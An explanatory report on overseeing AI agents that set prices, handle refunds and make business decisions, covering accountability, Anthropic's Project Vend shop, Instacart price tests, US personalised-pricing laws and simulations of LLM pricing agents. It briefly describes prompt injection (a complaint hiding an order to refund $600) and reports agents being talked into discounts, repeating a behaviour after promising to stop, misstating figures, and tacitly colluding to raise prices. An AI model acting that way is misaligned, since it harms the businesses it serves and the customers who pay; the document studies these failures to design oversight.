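# AI agents in pricing, fraud detection, equipment maintenance, customer priority and workforce decisions: what oversight each needs and who is accountable

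## What does it mean for an AI agent to act, and for someone to own the action?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out several steps through a business's computer systems. Most agents that companies now install run on a large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, while an agent can also look up an order, change a price in a catalogue or send money. Companies use agents, or are trying them out, to set prices, block or clear suspicious payments, recommend repairs to machinery, rank customers, and advise on hiring, scheduling and dismissing staff. Somebody bears the consequences of a mistake in any of these jobs, and the software cannot be held accountable for it. The deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system (as distinct from the provider that built it), must therefore decide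 which actions an agent may take alone and who is accountable for them.

The word "agent" has no agreed definition, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its guidance for companies, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to the framework, most agents plan with some independence and act over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. The AI company Anthropic uses a looser definition in its research on agents, counting any AI system with tools that let it take actions. IMDA also distinguishes the range of actions an agent has permission to take from how freely it picks its own steps. An agent that follows a detailed written procedure has little freedom, but it can still do a good deal of damage if the procedure ends in a bank transfer.

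### One refund request, three kinds of software

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a $60 kettle arrived broken, and asks for the money back.

The shop might use a fixed rule, written by a programmer, that refunds any claim under $100 made within 30 days of delivery. The software checks the amount and the number of days since delivery, then sends the payment. Only the payment changes anything outside the software, and a person chose the conditions for it months earlier. The rule cannot take account of a photograph of the kettle or anything the customer says to argue the case.

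Or the shop might use a predictive score. A statistical model, fitted to past claims, estimates a 12% chance that this one is false. That estimate doesn't affect the customer until it is used, perhaps by a clerk or by another fixed rule that pays every claim scoring below 30%. Much of what matters about the system is the choice of 30%, which did not come from the model.

The shop gives an AI agent a goal (settle complaints in line with the refund policy) and a set of tools. The agent first gathers information by reading the message, looking up the order, opening the carrier's delivery record and checking the policy. Then it may return the $60, close the order, email an apology, send a replacement kettle and leave a note on the customer's file. Each of these later steps changes something outside the agent, and nobody decided in advance which ones it would take or in what order. A differently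 worded complaint about the same kettle might have led to a different sequence.

This is why IMDA treats the power to write to a system as riskier than the power only to read from it. Agents can also go wrong in more ways. A language model can make up a fact and plan around it, or send the wrong amount to the payment system. Someone can hide instructions in text that the agent will read, which is called prompt injection, so the complaint about the kettle could contain an order to refund $600. Errors can spread between agents. In IMDA's example, one agent invents a stock figure and other agents down the line then reorder far too much or too little.

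### Recommending, preparing and executing

The same refund agent can stop at different points. It can recommend a refund by telling a clerk that the delivery record supports the claim, and leave the clerk to make the payment. It can prepare the refund by filling in the payment form and drafting the email, then wait for a click. Or it can execute the refund by sending the money itself, and the clerk finds out later or not at all.

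The difference between recommending an action and preparing it affects how closely people check it. A clerk who has to make the payment must at least open the order, and may then see a reason to doubt it, whereas a clerk who only has to click can agree without looking at anything. IMDA worries here about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. In May 2026 it added case studies on the problem to its guidance, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's note *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

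Most of what people can do about an agent's actions is either prior approval or later review. Under prior approval, a person must accept a proposed action before it takes effect. Under later review, the agent acts first and a person checks some or all of its actions afterwards. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement ranging between these two. In the first, a person directs and approves every step. In the second, the agent asks for approval before significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can take over at any time. In the third, it asks only before critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. In the fourth, it never asks, and the company may audit its actions afterwards.

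IMDA wants human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. Read strictly, this would require a person to approve every small refund and every apology. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent work becomes impractical at scale, so other controls have to cover the actions people can't review.

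A permission limit restricts what an agent can do, and the connected system enforces it. If the payment system rejects any refund above $100 from the agent, an agent that makes a mistake or is manipulated cannot refund $600 in a single payment. Writing "never refund more than $100" into the agent's instructions is much weaker, because the model may misapply the instruction or a hostile message may override it. A sensible rule of thumb from IMDA is that users should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves.

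Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, to examine how much oversight people choose to exercise. Newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, but acknowledges that part of the change may come from people switching off a default they disliked. The interpretation fits programmers, who can often see the work as it happens, but an agent handling refunds overnight may have nobody there to interrupt it.

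### How far companies have gone

The most quoted adoption figures come from a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey defines an agent as a system that can plan and execute several steps of a workflow on its own, which is close to the definition given above.

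The 40% shrinks a good deal once one asks which function. The trade publication IDM sets out the breakdown for respondents from organisations of every size, in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. IT leads, at 12%. The functions closest to prices, fraud, repairs, customers and staff all come lower:

| Business function | Respondents who report scaling agents there |
|---|---|
| Service operations | 9% |
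| Marketing and sales | 8% |
| Human resources | 7% |
| Risk, legal and compliance | 5% |
| Supply chain and inventory | 5% |
| Manufacturing | 3% |

The adoption figures also come largely from senior managers, who may have only a rough idea of what an agent does day to day. Of the roughly 1,490 respondents who described their own use of AI at work, more than seven in ten held executive or senior management posts. More important for oversight, the figures don't distinguish agents that recommend from agents that execute, so a company that lets an agent draft refund decisions is counted the same way as one that lets it pay the refunds.

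Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (single requests from a model to an outside system) made by its business customers' agents in late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and only 0.8% looked irreversible.

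That last figure is only partly reassuring. It still comes to about 8,000 actions in the sample, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which a refund agent would send routinely. The method also has gaps, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. The data cover one provider, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified them. Each call was classified separately, so the method would miss a series of steps that look harmless individually but cause harm together. Anthropic also could not tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated. The safest conclusion is that agents had reached business operations by early 2026 but still worked mostly in programming.

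### Who answers for the refund

If the agent wrongly turns down the customer with the broken kettle, responsibility, accountability and legal liability are separate questions. Responsibility concerns who did the task, which here was the agent. Accountability concerns who must explain the refusal, put it right and stop it from happening again. Legal liability concerns who pays if a court or regulator takes up the case, and statutes and judges settle that.

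Everyday usage blurs the first two, which can get companies into trouble. IMDA illustrates how a deployer might divide responsibilities: leaders define what agents may do, product teams build and test them, security teams defend them, and users follow the usage policy. This division is sensible, but all four groups could do their part without anyone in particular answering for the kettle. Guy Pearce, a consultant interviewed in Bonderud's *AI decision-making* on IBM's website, warns that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability." IMDA does hold that the deploying organisation and the people who oversee the agents stay accountable, but naming an organisation doesn't identify which person in it must answer for an action.

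The remedy is an accountable owner, a named person who answers for an agent's actions in one business process and has the authority to limit, change or stop the agent. For refunds, that might be the head of customer service. The authority matters as much as the name, because without it the owner cannot prevent the agent's mistakes.

Discussions of this subject very often open with a two-part line attributed to IBM in 1979: "A computer can never be held accountable" and "Therefore a computer must never make a management decision". Bonderud cites an "IBM Training Manual, 1979", and *Decoding Duty of Care in the Agentic AI Era* (Das, 2026) also attributes the line to a training manual. Neither gives a source.

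There is little evidence of where the page came from. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a tweet of February 2017, whose poster said that the page came from internal IBM training in 1979. The same person later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. Jonty Wareing asked IBM's corporate archives about it, but staff there searched several times and found nothing; apparently branch offices often produced material that nobody archived. In Metabunk's forum thread *IBM*, one contributor argues that a genuine training handout is more likely than an elaborate hoax, partly because text from another sheet shows faintly through the paper. That text lists a computer's authority, its responsibility (to do as the programmer directed) and its accountability ("none whatsoever"). A forum thread is weak evidence, but the argument is reasonable.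 The page is probably real, though nobody has shown that it was IBM policy or even a manual.

Whatever its origin, the 1979 line is flawed because it assumes that whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. The Metabunk contributor who thinks the page is genuine still disagrees with the line, arguing that the person who delegated authority to the tool is accountable. That seems right for the fixed refund rule, since a manager can read the rule, approve it and defend it afterwards. It is harder to apply to the agent because nobody wrote down its steps, so a manager who delegates to it takes on actions that he or she has not seen and may not be able to predict. The line doesn't justify a ban on computer decisions, but it is more useful as a warning that delegation needs an owner who can find out what the agent did.

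### Which actions need the most oversight

An owner cannot watch everything an agent does. Four properties mostly determine how much oversight an action needs.

The first factor is speed, which determines whether a check can happen in time. An agent can issue a refund in seconds, and if it has misread the policy, it could repeat the mistake in hundreds of conversations before the morning shift. A weekly review would find the mistakes too late to prevent them. How much that matters depends on whether the action is reversible, meaning that people can undo its effects with little effort or expense before anyone is seriously harmed. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can be moved, with one that sends emails outside the company, which can't be taken back.

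The other two properties get less attention, perhaps because they concern people more than systems. One is who bears the harm. If the agent pays a false claim, the shop loses $60 and has a strong reason to find out why. If it refuses an honest claim, the customer loses the $60 and the shop is better off in the short run, so the same department may well investigate that error less thoroughly. Where outsiders bear the harm, they need a way to complain to a person who can reverse the decision.

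The remaining property is whether an error becomes visible without anyone looking for it. Customers complain when they are refused a refund but mostly keep quiet when they are overpaid, so an agent that refunded everybody would draw few complaints. A reviewer would notice the problem only by checking a random sample of closed cases, including those nobody complained about. Later review is usually enough for an action that is slow, is reversible, harms only the company and produces visible errors. If an action has none of these four properties, the choice is between prior approval and not using an agent.

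The five settings differ on these properties. A dismissal leaves time for a check but is hard to undo, and the worker bears the consequences; a rejected applicant may never learn that there was an error. Repair advice also leaves time for a check, but a fault the agent misses can stay hidden until the machine breaks and hurts someone. A blocked payment takes effect at once, and the honest customer soon calls the bank, while a fraud that gets through goes unnoticed until the victim reads a statement. A low place in a queue is easy to correct if the waiting customer finds out about it. An agent can change a price and reverse it within seconds, but by then some buyers have paid the changed price, and they can seldom see what others paid.

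## What goes wrong when an agent sets one company's prices?

The online shop that sells the $60 kettle first had to decide that a kettle costs $60. If the shop gives that job to an agent, the agent goes through the same loop for every product, perhaps many times a day:

1. It gathers data on stock, demand, rivals' prices and sometimes the individual customer. Here it finds 400 kettles in the warehouse, slow sales and a rival charging $56.
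2. It proposes a new price of $57.
3. Automatic checks compare the proposal with the shop's rules. The shop paid $42 for each kettle, so $57 still leaves a profit, and the rules allow a cut of 5%.
4. The shop's catalogue publishes the price on the website and in the app.
5. Customers buy the kettle or don't, and the sales figures go into the next round.

Because of the last step, one misreading can lead to a series of bad prices. Suppose the shop's payment page stops working on phones. Sales drop, and the agent mistakes the drop for weak demand and cuts the price. Sales stay low because the price wasn't the problem, so the agent cuts it again.

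Retailers used automatic repricing long before language models, often with simple rules such as staying 1% below the cheapest rival. But an agent may answer customers' messages and be persuaded by their arguments, and it may have access to whatever the shop knows about them. The shop may therefore lose money on prices it never meant to offer, and customers may unknowingly pay different prices for the same kettle.

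### Claude runs a shop

*Project Vend* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, partnered with Anthropic, and its staff restocked the shelves. Claude was told to make a profit and not to let its balance fall below zero. It could search the web, contact wholesalers, keep notes, talk to customers on the office messaging system and change prices at the checkout.

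The shop lost money, and the steepest loss came from metal cubes. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others made similar requests. Claude quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost, then offered a large batch for less than it had paid. It also missed an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. Claude replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price in response to high demand only once all month, on a citrus fruit, from $2.50 to $2.95.

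Customers also persuaded Claude to issue discount codes and to reduce prices it had already quoted, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claude agreed and announced that it would stop offering the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

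Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The stock system now always showed Claude what it had paid for each item. New instructions made Claude check prices and delivery times before answering requests, so its quotes tended to have higher prices and longer delivery times but be more realistic. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. But Anthropic acknowledged that the shop could not yet reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

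Anthropic also gave Claude a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash. The manager demanded a margin of at least 50% on every price and said that all financial decisions needed its approval. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But while the manager turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, it granted about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and in both cases the shop gave up all the revenue from the sale. Anthropic suspects that the shop started to make money in spite of its manager, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

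The manager's arithmetic was not reliable either. In one message, it reported $2,649.20 in revenue towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when it was actually $12,350.80. Both agents were also ready to lock in a price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January. They dropped the plan only when an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

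The comparison between the phases is rough. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions together, so nobody can say how much each change helped, and staff had also begun to tire of pressing Claude for deals. The customers were unusual too, since many of them enjoyed tricking Claude. Ordinary shoppers would probably try less hard to trick it, although people who could make real money by doing so might try harder. Both phases used models that are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may resist better.

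The errors suggest different remedies. Claude sold cubes at a loss partly because it didn't know their cost, and better data can fix that. It gave discounts because people asked nicely, which Anthropic attributes to the model's training to be helpful. Better prompts reduced that problem in the second phase. A shop with more at stake would also want a permission limit, such as a checkout that rejects any discount code a person has not created.

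### Ten small cuts

A limit in the checkout or catalogue only helps if it restricts the right thing. Suppose the kettle shop lets its agent cut a price by at most 5% at a time, with no cumulative limit. The first cut takes the kettle from $60 to $57, and each later cut takes 5% off the new price. The seventh brings it to $41.90, just below the $42 that the shop paid. After ten cuts it is $35.92, or about 60% of the original price (0.95^10). If the agent reviews prices every hour, the broken payment page could cause all ten cuts in one day without the agent breaking the rule.

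Raising the price back takes longer than cutting it did. Ten rises of 5% only bring it to $58.52, because each rise is calculated from a lower price than the cut it is meant to undo.

The remedy is to measure every change against a fixed reference, such as the last price that a person approved. If the catalogue rejects any price more than 15% below $60, it will accept the third cut, to $51.44, and reject the fourth, to $48.87. The reference must not reset automatically overnight, or the agent can continue cutting in the morning. The shop also needs a separate floor tied to cost. If the supplier raises the cost of a kettle from $42 to $55, the 15% limit would still let the agent sell it at a loss for $51.44.

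The shop could send the refused price to a person instead of discarding it. In a staged design, the agent puts a proposed price on a holding list, and it goes into the catalogue only after an operator approves it. To judge the $48.87 kettle, the operator needs to see its cost, the total change since the last approval and the evidence behind the proposal. A graph showing phone sales falling to zero within a minute would point to the payment page, whereas a note from the agent blaming weak demand would hide the problem. The approval should expire quickly, because stock and costs may change before anyone publishes the price.

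In Project Vend's second phase, Anthropic deliberately withheld the payment interface from Claude, so Claude always had to check with a person before buying stock. Anthropic did not report a similar barrier for selling prices, where many of the shop's losses began.

Staging every price would be a mistake, though. If a shop sells 5,000 products and its agent proposes new prices for a tenth of them each day, someone has to review 500 proposals. At 30 seconds each, that takes more than four hours, and few people would still be reading the proposals by the third hour. It makes more sense to stage only the proposals that fall outside the limits.

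### The Instacart price tests

A shop's accounts will eventually show that a kettle was sold below cost, but not that a price was unfair to a customer. *Same Cart Different Price* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2025) reports an attempt to expose differences between customers' prices on Instacart, a company through which people order groceries from local shops. Groundwork Collaborative, an American advocacy group, ran the study in September 2025 with two other American organisations, Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union. In 2022 Instacart had bought Eversight, whose software uses AI to run price experiments. Nothing in the study suggests that Eversight was a language-model agent, so this is a case of older automation, but it is relevant because an agent could easily run the same kind of experiment.

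The researchers held five shopping sessions, four by video call and one in a conference room. In each, participants opened Instacart at the same time, chose the same shop and added the same 18 to 20 items to their baskets. They took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. The researchers used two Target shops and three Safeway shops, mostly with in-person collection so that delivery would not affect the prices. Of the 437 people who sent in data, 193 supplied screenshots complete enough to analyse.

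About 74% of the items had more than one price. Among those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs from one Safeway in Washington had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. The total price of a basket varied by about 7% on average.

The study uses that 7% to estimate a difference of about $1,200 a year for a household of four, a figure politicians have often quoted. The estimate is probably too high for most families. The study's totals for each shop imply gaps of between 4.5% and 8.4% from the cheapest basket to the most expensive, so $1,200 is roughly the difference between a family that always gets the lowest prices and one that always gets the highest. If Instacart assigned prices at random and regrouped customers from time to time, much of that difference would even out.

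Whether the assignment was random matters more than the size of the gap. Instacart replied that the tests were short, limited and randomised, that ten retail partners took part, and that it placed customers in test groups by product category and location without using personal or demographic data. The study's analysis partly supports this. The researchers looked for links between the prices people saw and their age, income, sex, race or previous use of Instacart, and found only small differences that chance could explain. The study had 193 participants, who did not represent the population, so it could have missed a modest effect. It provides evidence that prices were unequal, but not that Instacart charged people more because of who they were.

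Instacart acknowledged, however, that makers of packaged goods may use behavioural data to decide which discounts they offer through its advertising service. Its marketing said that shoppers in the experiments did not know they were taking part. Some shoppers saw a bottle of ketchup at $4.99 with a crossed-out price of $5.29, while others saw the same $4.99 with a crossed-out price of $5.59. They would all have paid the same amount, but some would have believed they were getting a better deal.

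Instacart stopped the programme on 22 December 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation* reports that the company promised families would now see the same prices when ordering the same items from the same shop at the same time.

### The law in December 2026

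When the study appeared, American lawmakers were already working on personalised pricing, which means using data about a customer to set that customer's price. Critics and several of the new laws call it surveillance pricing. *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a survey of the state rules by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, sets out most of the dates and exceptions in the table below. The table omits California's AB 325 because it concerns algorithms that use competitors' data.

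| Place | Main rule | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Sellers must disclose that an algorithm set a price from the customer's personal data | Since 10 November 2025 |
| New York State, One Fair Price Act | Would replace the disclosure duty with a ban, with exceptions for some discounts | 180 days after becoming law; still awaiting the governor on 24 November 2026 |
| New York City, Int. 891-A | Bans surveillance pricing and makes businesses explain prices on request | One year after becoming law |
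| Maryland | Large food shops and food delivery services may not use personal data to charge an individual more for most groceries | Since 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Bans surveillance pricing by retailers and delivery services; most other online sellers must disclose it | From 1 July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Bans prices based on personal data for groceries and household supplies | From 1 August 2027 |

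The New York legislature passed the One Fair Price Act on 4 June 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to act on it, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026), although that headline wrongly implies the bill is already law. On 24 November, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026) still described the bill as awaiting her signature. Its wording might change even if she signs it, because New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it the following year.

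New York City's council passed its own measure on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports it and had 30 days to sign. According to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*, the measure becomes law without his signature unless he vetoes it. Businesses would have to comply from late 2027.

The city measure would restrict what data a pricing agent may read as well as what it may charge. A shop could still offer a discount based on a customer's past purchases there. But Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz point out that the shop could not combine that history with browsing records or profiles from outside companies, even if the customer would pay less. A language-model agent with access to the whole customer file might combine them without being asked. Customers would also have the right to ask which personal data the business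 considered in setting a price, and how. To answer, the shop would need a record of the data the agent received, since an explanation the agent writes afterwards may be wrong.

Fines under the city measure can reach $1,000 per violation, and each affected customer or transaction counts as a separate violation. An agent that sold 3,000 kettles overnight at forbidden prices could therefore expose the shop to fines of up to $3 million, for a product that brings in $180,000 at full price. The state bill would allow up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. In Maryland, the attorney general must give a business 45 days to correct a violation before taking action. New Jersey allows some price differences that reflect costs, but they may change only once in 24 hours, so an agent that reviews prices every hour would have to keep to that limit.

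Most of these rules apply to prices based on personal data, so if Instacart really did assign prices at random, its tests would probably fall outside many of the laws they helped to inspire. WHYY's *New Jersey Gov. Sherrill signs the Fair Price Protection Act* reports that Governor Mikie Sherrill cited the $1,200 figure in support of the law, which she signed in July 2026. A lawyer might argue that Instacart needed a customer's account to keep her in one test group, and that the account is personal data. On the plainer reading, though, the statutes address prices based on who a person is, and a seller could still randomly quote $3.99 to one customer and $4.79 to another.

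At federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, published a proposed enforcement policy statement on 19 August 2026 explaining how it means to apply the existing general prohibition on unfair or deceptive practices to personalised pricing. It would not ban the practice. According to *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026), where customers reasonably expect the same price for everyone, a business should disclose that the price is personalised, on what basis, and which kinds of data it used. Telling a customer that a price is "specially selected" could itself be misleading.

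The draft's examples show what worries the agency. A food delivery company charges more because its data suggest that the customer can't easily leave home, and a hotel raises the rate for someone travelling to a funeral. Willkie (2026) lists both, along with a ride-sharing company that charges more when a user has no competitor's app on their phone.

The agency received more than 3,700 comments on the draft before the comment period closed on 25 September, according to National Law Review's *FTC to Launch New Study on Personalized Pricing*. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December. Instead, on 28 October FTC (2026) announced orders requiring nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food delivery firms to hand over information on their use of personalised pricing.

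### Bans against discounts

Supporters of a ban think a price should depend on supply and demand. In the New York Attorney General's *New Yorkers Join Attorney General James in Celebrating the Passage*, the head of a local food alliance objects to two neighbours paying different prices for the same loaf because of the data an algorithm has on them. Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026) describes a more practical argument from the FTC's draft. A shopper who doesn't know that a price depends on her data has no reason to look for another seller or protect the data, so competition cannot correct the price.

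That argument alone would justify disclosure, which New York already requires. Groundwork Collaborative doubts that disclosure helps much. Customers can't tell from New York's notice which data the seller used or whether that data raised the price, and they have no obvious next step. This doubt seems right for groceries, where few people will abandon a full basket because of a one-line notice. It is less convincing for flights and hotel rooms, because many people compare those prices anyway.

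Retailers say that bans will cost customers money. Mike Durant, head of New York's association of grocery stores, said that members would stop offering loyalty programmes under the state bill as drafted, according to WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026). New Jersey's main business association warned that customers would lose coupons and shop owners would lose efficiency. Instacart argued that shops have always tested prices and that the tests help them keep essential items affordable. It advertised that Eversight's software could raise a grocer's sales by 1% to 3%, but that is a vendor's claim and doesn't show who benefits.

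The prediction about loyalty programmes looks exaggerated. The New York bill protects programmes that customers choose to join, and allows coupons based on what a family often buys. But the retailers are right that some discounts would end. According to a memo from the attorney general's office, which supports the bill, a shop could no longer offer a discount to persuade a customer to buy an item already in the basket. Some customers would miss these discounts, and they may well be the ones who hesitate because they are short of money.

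Sherrill defended the New Jersey law by saying that deals are fine and surcharges are not, but the two are hard to tell apart. At a Safeway in Seattle, 62% of the participants in the Instacart study saw a box of crackers at $4.89, and 8% saw it at $3.99. The study describes the highest price as 23% above the lowest, but the lowest could equally be described as an 18% discount from the price most participants saw. Whether there was a surcharge depends on which price counts as normal, and the seller usually decides that. This is why the New York measures regulate the reference price from which a seller calculates a discount, and require the conditions for getting the discount to be public.

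The evidence that companies already charge people more based on their personal data is weaker than speeches on the subject suggest. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) mentions an investigation, cited by the council, in which a television cost $499 or $599 on Target's app depending on where the shopper's phone was. Many of the companies under suspicion deny the practice. The case for banning it for groceries rests mainly on customers being unable to detect it or easily avoid buying food, which are good reasons even without proof of widespread harm. Extending the ban to nearly everything, as New York's two measures do, requires more evidence than anyone had published by the end of 2026, though the FTC's orders may produce some.

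### What the pricing owner should approve

For the kettle shop, the accountable owner might be the head of pricing. That person can let the agent change prices alone as long as every customer sees the same price, the cumulative change stays within a set limit, and the price stays above a floor tied to current cost. The agent needs only stock levels, total sales and rivals' public prices, so the shop should block its access to customer files. The system should also stop the agent if sales or margins move in a way that the price cannot plausibly explain. This check would have caught the broken payment page.

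The owner should approve those limits and any later change to them. Prices below cost need approval each time, because the catalogue doesn't show whether the agent is clearing old stock or has misread the cost of an item such as a tungsten cube. Large increases in the price of essentials also need approval each time. If demand for bottled water jumps before a storm, an agent may propose an increase that satisfies every numerical rule but could hurt the shop's reputation, so a person should decide whether to allow it.

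Any scheme that gives different customers different prices, including a random test, needs the owner's approval before it starts. The owner should know which data the scheme uses, how far prices may differ, how long it will last and what customers will be told. The agent can then apply the approved discounts to customers who meet the published conditions, but it should not be able to invent a new discount during a conversation.

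When the agent sets a wrong price, the owner needs a list of everyone who bought at that price and a budget to refund those who overpaid.

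## Do competing pricing agents raise prices without being told to?

The kettle shop's agent checks a rival's price before it sets its own. If the rival uses an agent too, the two may react to each other many times a day. They might undercut each other until neither seller earns much, which benefits customers. Or each might learn that a price cut only provokes another, and keep its price high. Economists call this second pattern tacit collusion, because the sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. It leads to a supracompetitive price, which is higher than competing sellers would charge if each sought only its own immediate profit.

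### Why two sellers might stop undercutting

The standard model of this problem is Bertrand competition, in which sellers choose their prices at the same time and buyers go to the cheapest. Suppose two sellers each pay $10 for the same product, and 100 buyers want one each and will pay up to $20. Prices are in whole dollars. If both sellers charge $20, they split the buyers and each earns 50 × $10 = $500 per period. But either could drop to $19, win all 100 buyers and earn $900. The other's best reply would then be $18, and the undercutting would continue until the price was at or just above the $10 cost.

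That reasoning changes if the sellers compete repeatedly. Suppose each charges $20 for as long as the other does, but cuts to $10 permanently after any undercut. Undercutting now earns $900 once and nothing afterwards, while restraint earns $500 in every period. The better choice depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value to the seller today of a dollar earned next period. Restraint is worth 500 + 500δ + 500δ² + …, or 500/(1 − δ). This is at least the $900 from undercutting when δ is at least 4/9.

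A seller therefore needs to value next period's dollar at only about 45 cents. An agent that reprices daily easily meets this threshold, because at an interest rate of 10% a year, tomorrow's dollar is worth more than 99.9 cents today.

Restraint is harder with more sellers. Five sellers charging $20 would earn only $200 each, so the $900 from undercutting is more tempting and the threshold rises to 7/9. Restraint is also harder when sellers can't see each other's prices well. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for this effect. If the rival has only a 50% chance of noticing an undercut, the threshold in the two-seller example rises from 4/9 to 8/13, or about 0.62.

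In the example, two sellers can sustain a price of $20 without communicating, but they won't necessarily reach it. The same threats could support a price of $15, and two sellers who charge $10 forever have no reason to change. Experiments are needed to show whether pricing agents actually find the high prices.

### From Q-learning to language models

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known early experiment. It used Q-learning programs, which keep a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and update it by trial and error. Pairs of these programs learned to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating. If one undercut the other, the other cut its price for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

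The programs took a very long time to learn this. The researchers counted learning as complete only when a program's preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods, or more than 11 years for a shop that reprices hourly.

Most later experiments use the same market. Each product costs $1 to supply, and the products differ slightly, so a seller that charges a little more than its rival keeps some customers. With two sellers, the competitive price is about $1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about $1.92.

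Language models do not need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two firms its own GPT-4 agent and had the agents compete for 300 periods. In each period, an agent received both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 earlier periods, along with notes it had written. It was not told how demand worked, and it could communicate with the other agent only through its prices.

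The researchers compared two prompts, both reprinted in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026). Each told the agent to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The first also told it not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Neither mentioned cooperating or retaliating. In 21 runs with each prompt, both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price.

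Fish and colleagues suggest that the agents were trying to avoid price wars, which their notes often mentioned, especially under the first prompt. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers reset finished runs to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and ran the next step again. The agent then set a higher price than it had originally. This is better evidence than the notes alone, which might not have given the real reason for a price.

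The agents punished rivals' price cuts only mildly. A $1 cut by a rival was associated with a cut of about 10 cents in the next period under the first prompt, and only about 2 cents under the second. These responses were much milder than a permanent cut to cost, so the expectation of a price war probably mattered more than any actual price war.

Garra repeated the experiment with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and got weaker results. Under the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but under the second only 29% did, and the average price was below the competitive level. Fish and colleagues report that their main findings held for newer models too. Language-model agents also kept prices high without being told to in separate two-seller simulations by Neves and Bussmann (announced in Stanford Computational Antitrust Project, *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust*,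 2026). Agents do raise prices without instructions in simulations, but a sentence in the prompt can be enough to prevent it.

### How the agent is set up

Settings other than the prompt also matter. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller wins every buyer, as in the $10 example. Most older learning programs end up pricing close to cost in this market, although some need millions of periods to get there. The researchers tested agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash in two set-ups.

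In one set-up, the agent picks a price every period after reading the raw history of the last 100 periods, including the rival's prices. In the other, the agent receives a summary of its sales and profit at each price it has charged, and is never given the rival's prices. Every 25 periods it produces a set of probabilities, from which the software draws its prices.

Buyers kept 15% of the surplus (the gap between what they were willing to pay and what the product cost to supply) when two raw-history agents competed, and 95% when two summary agents competed.

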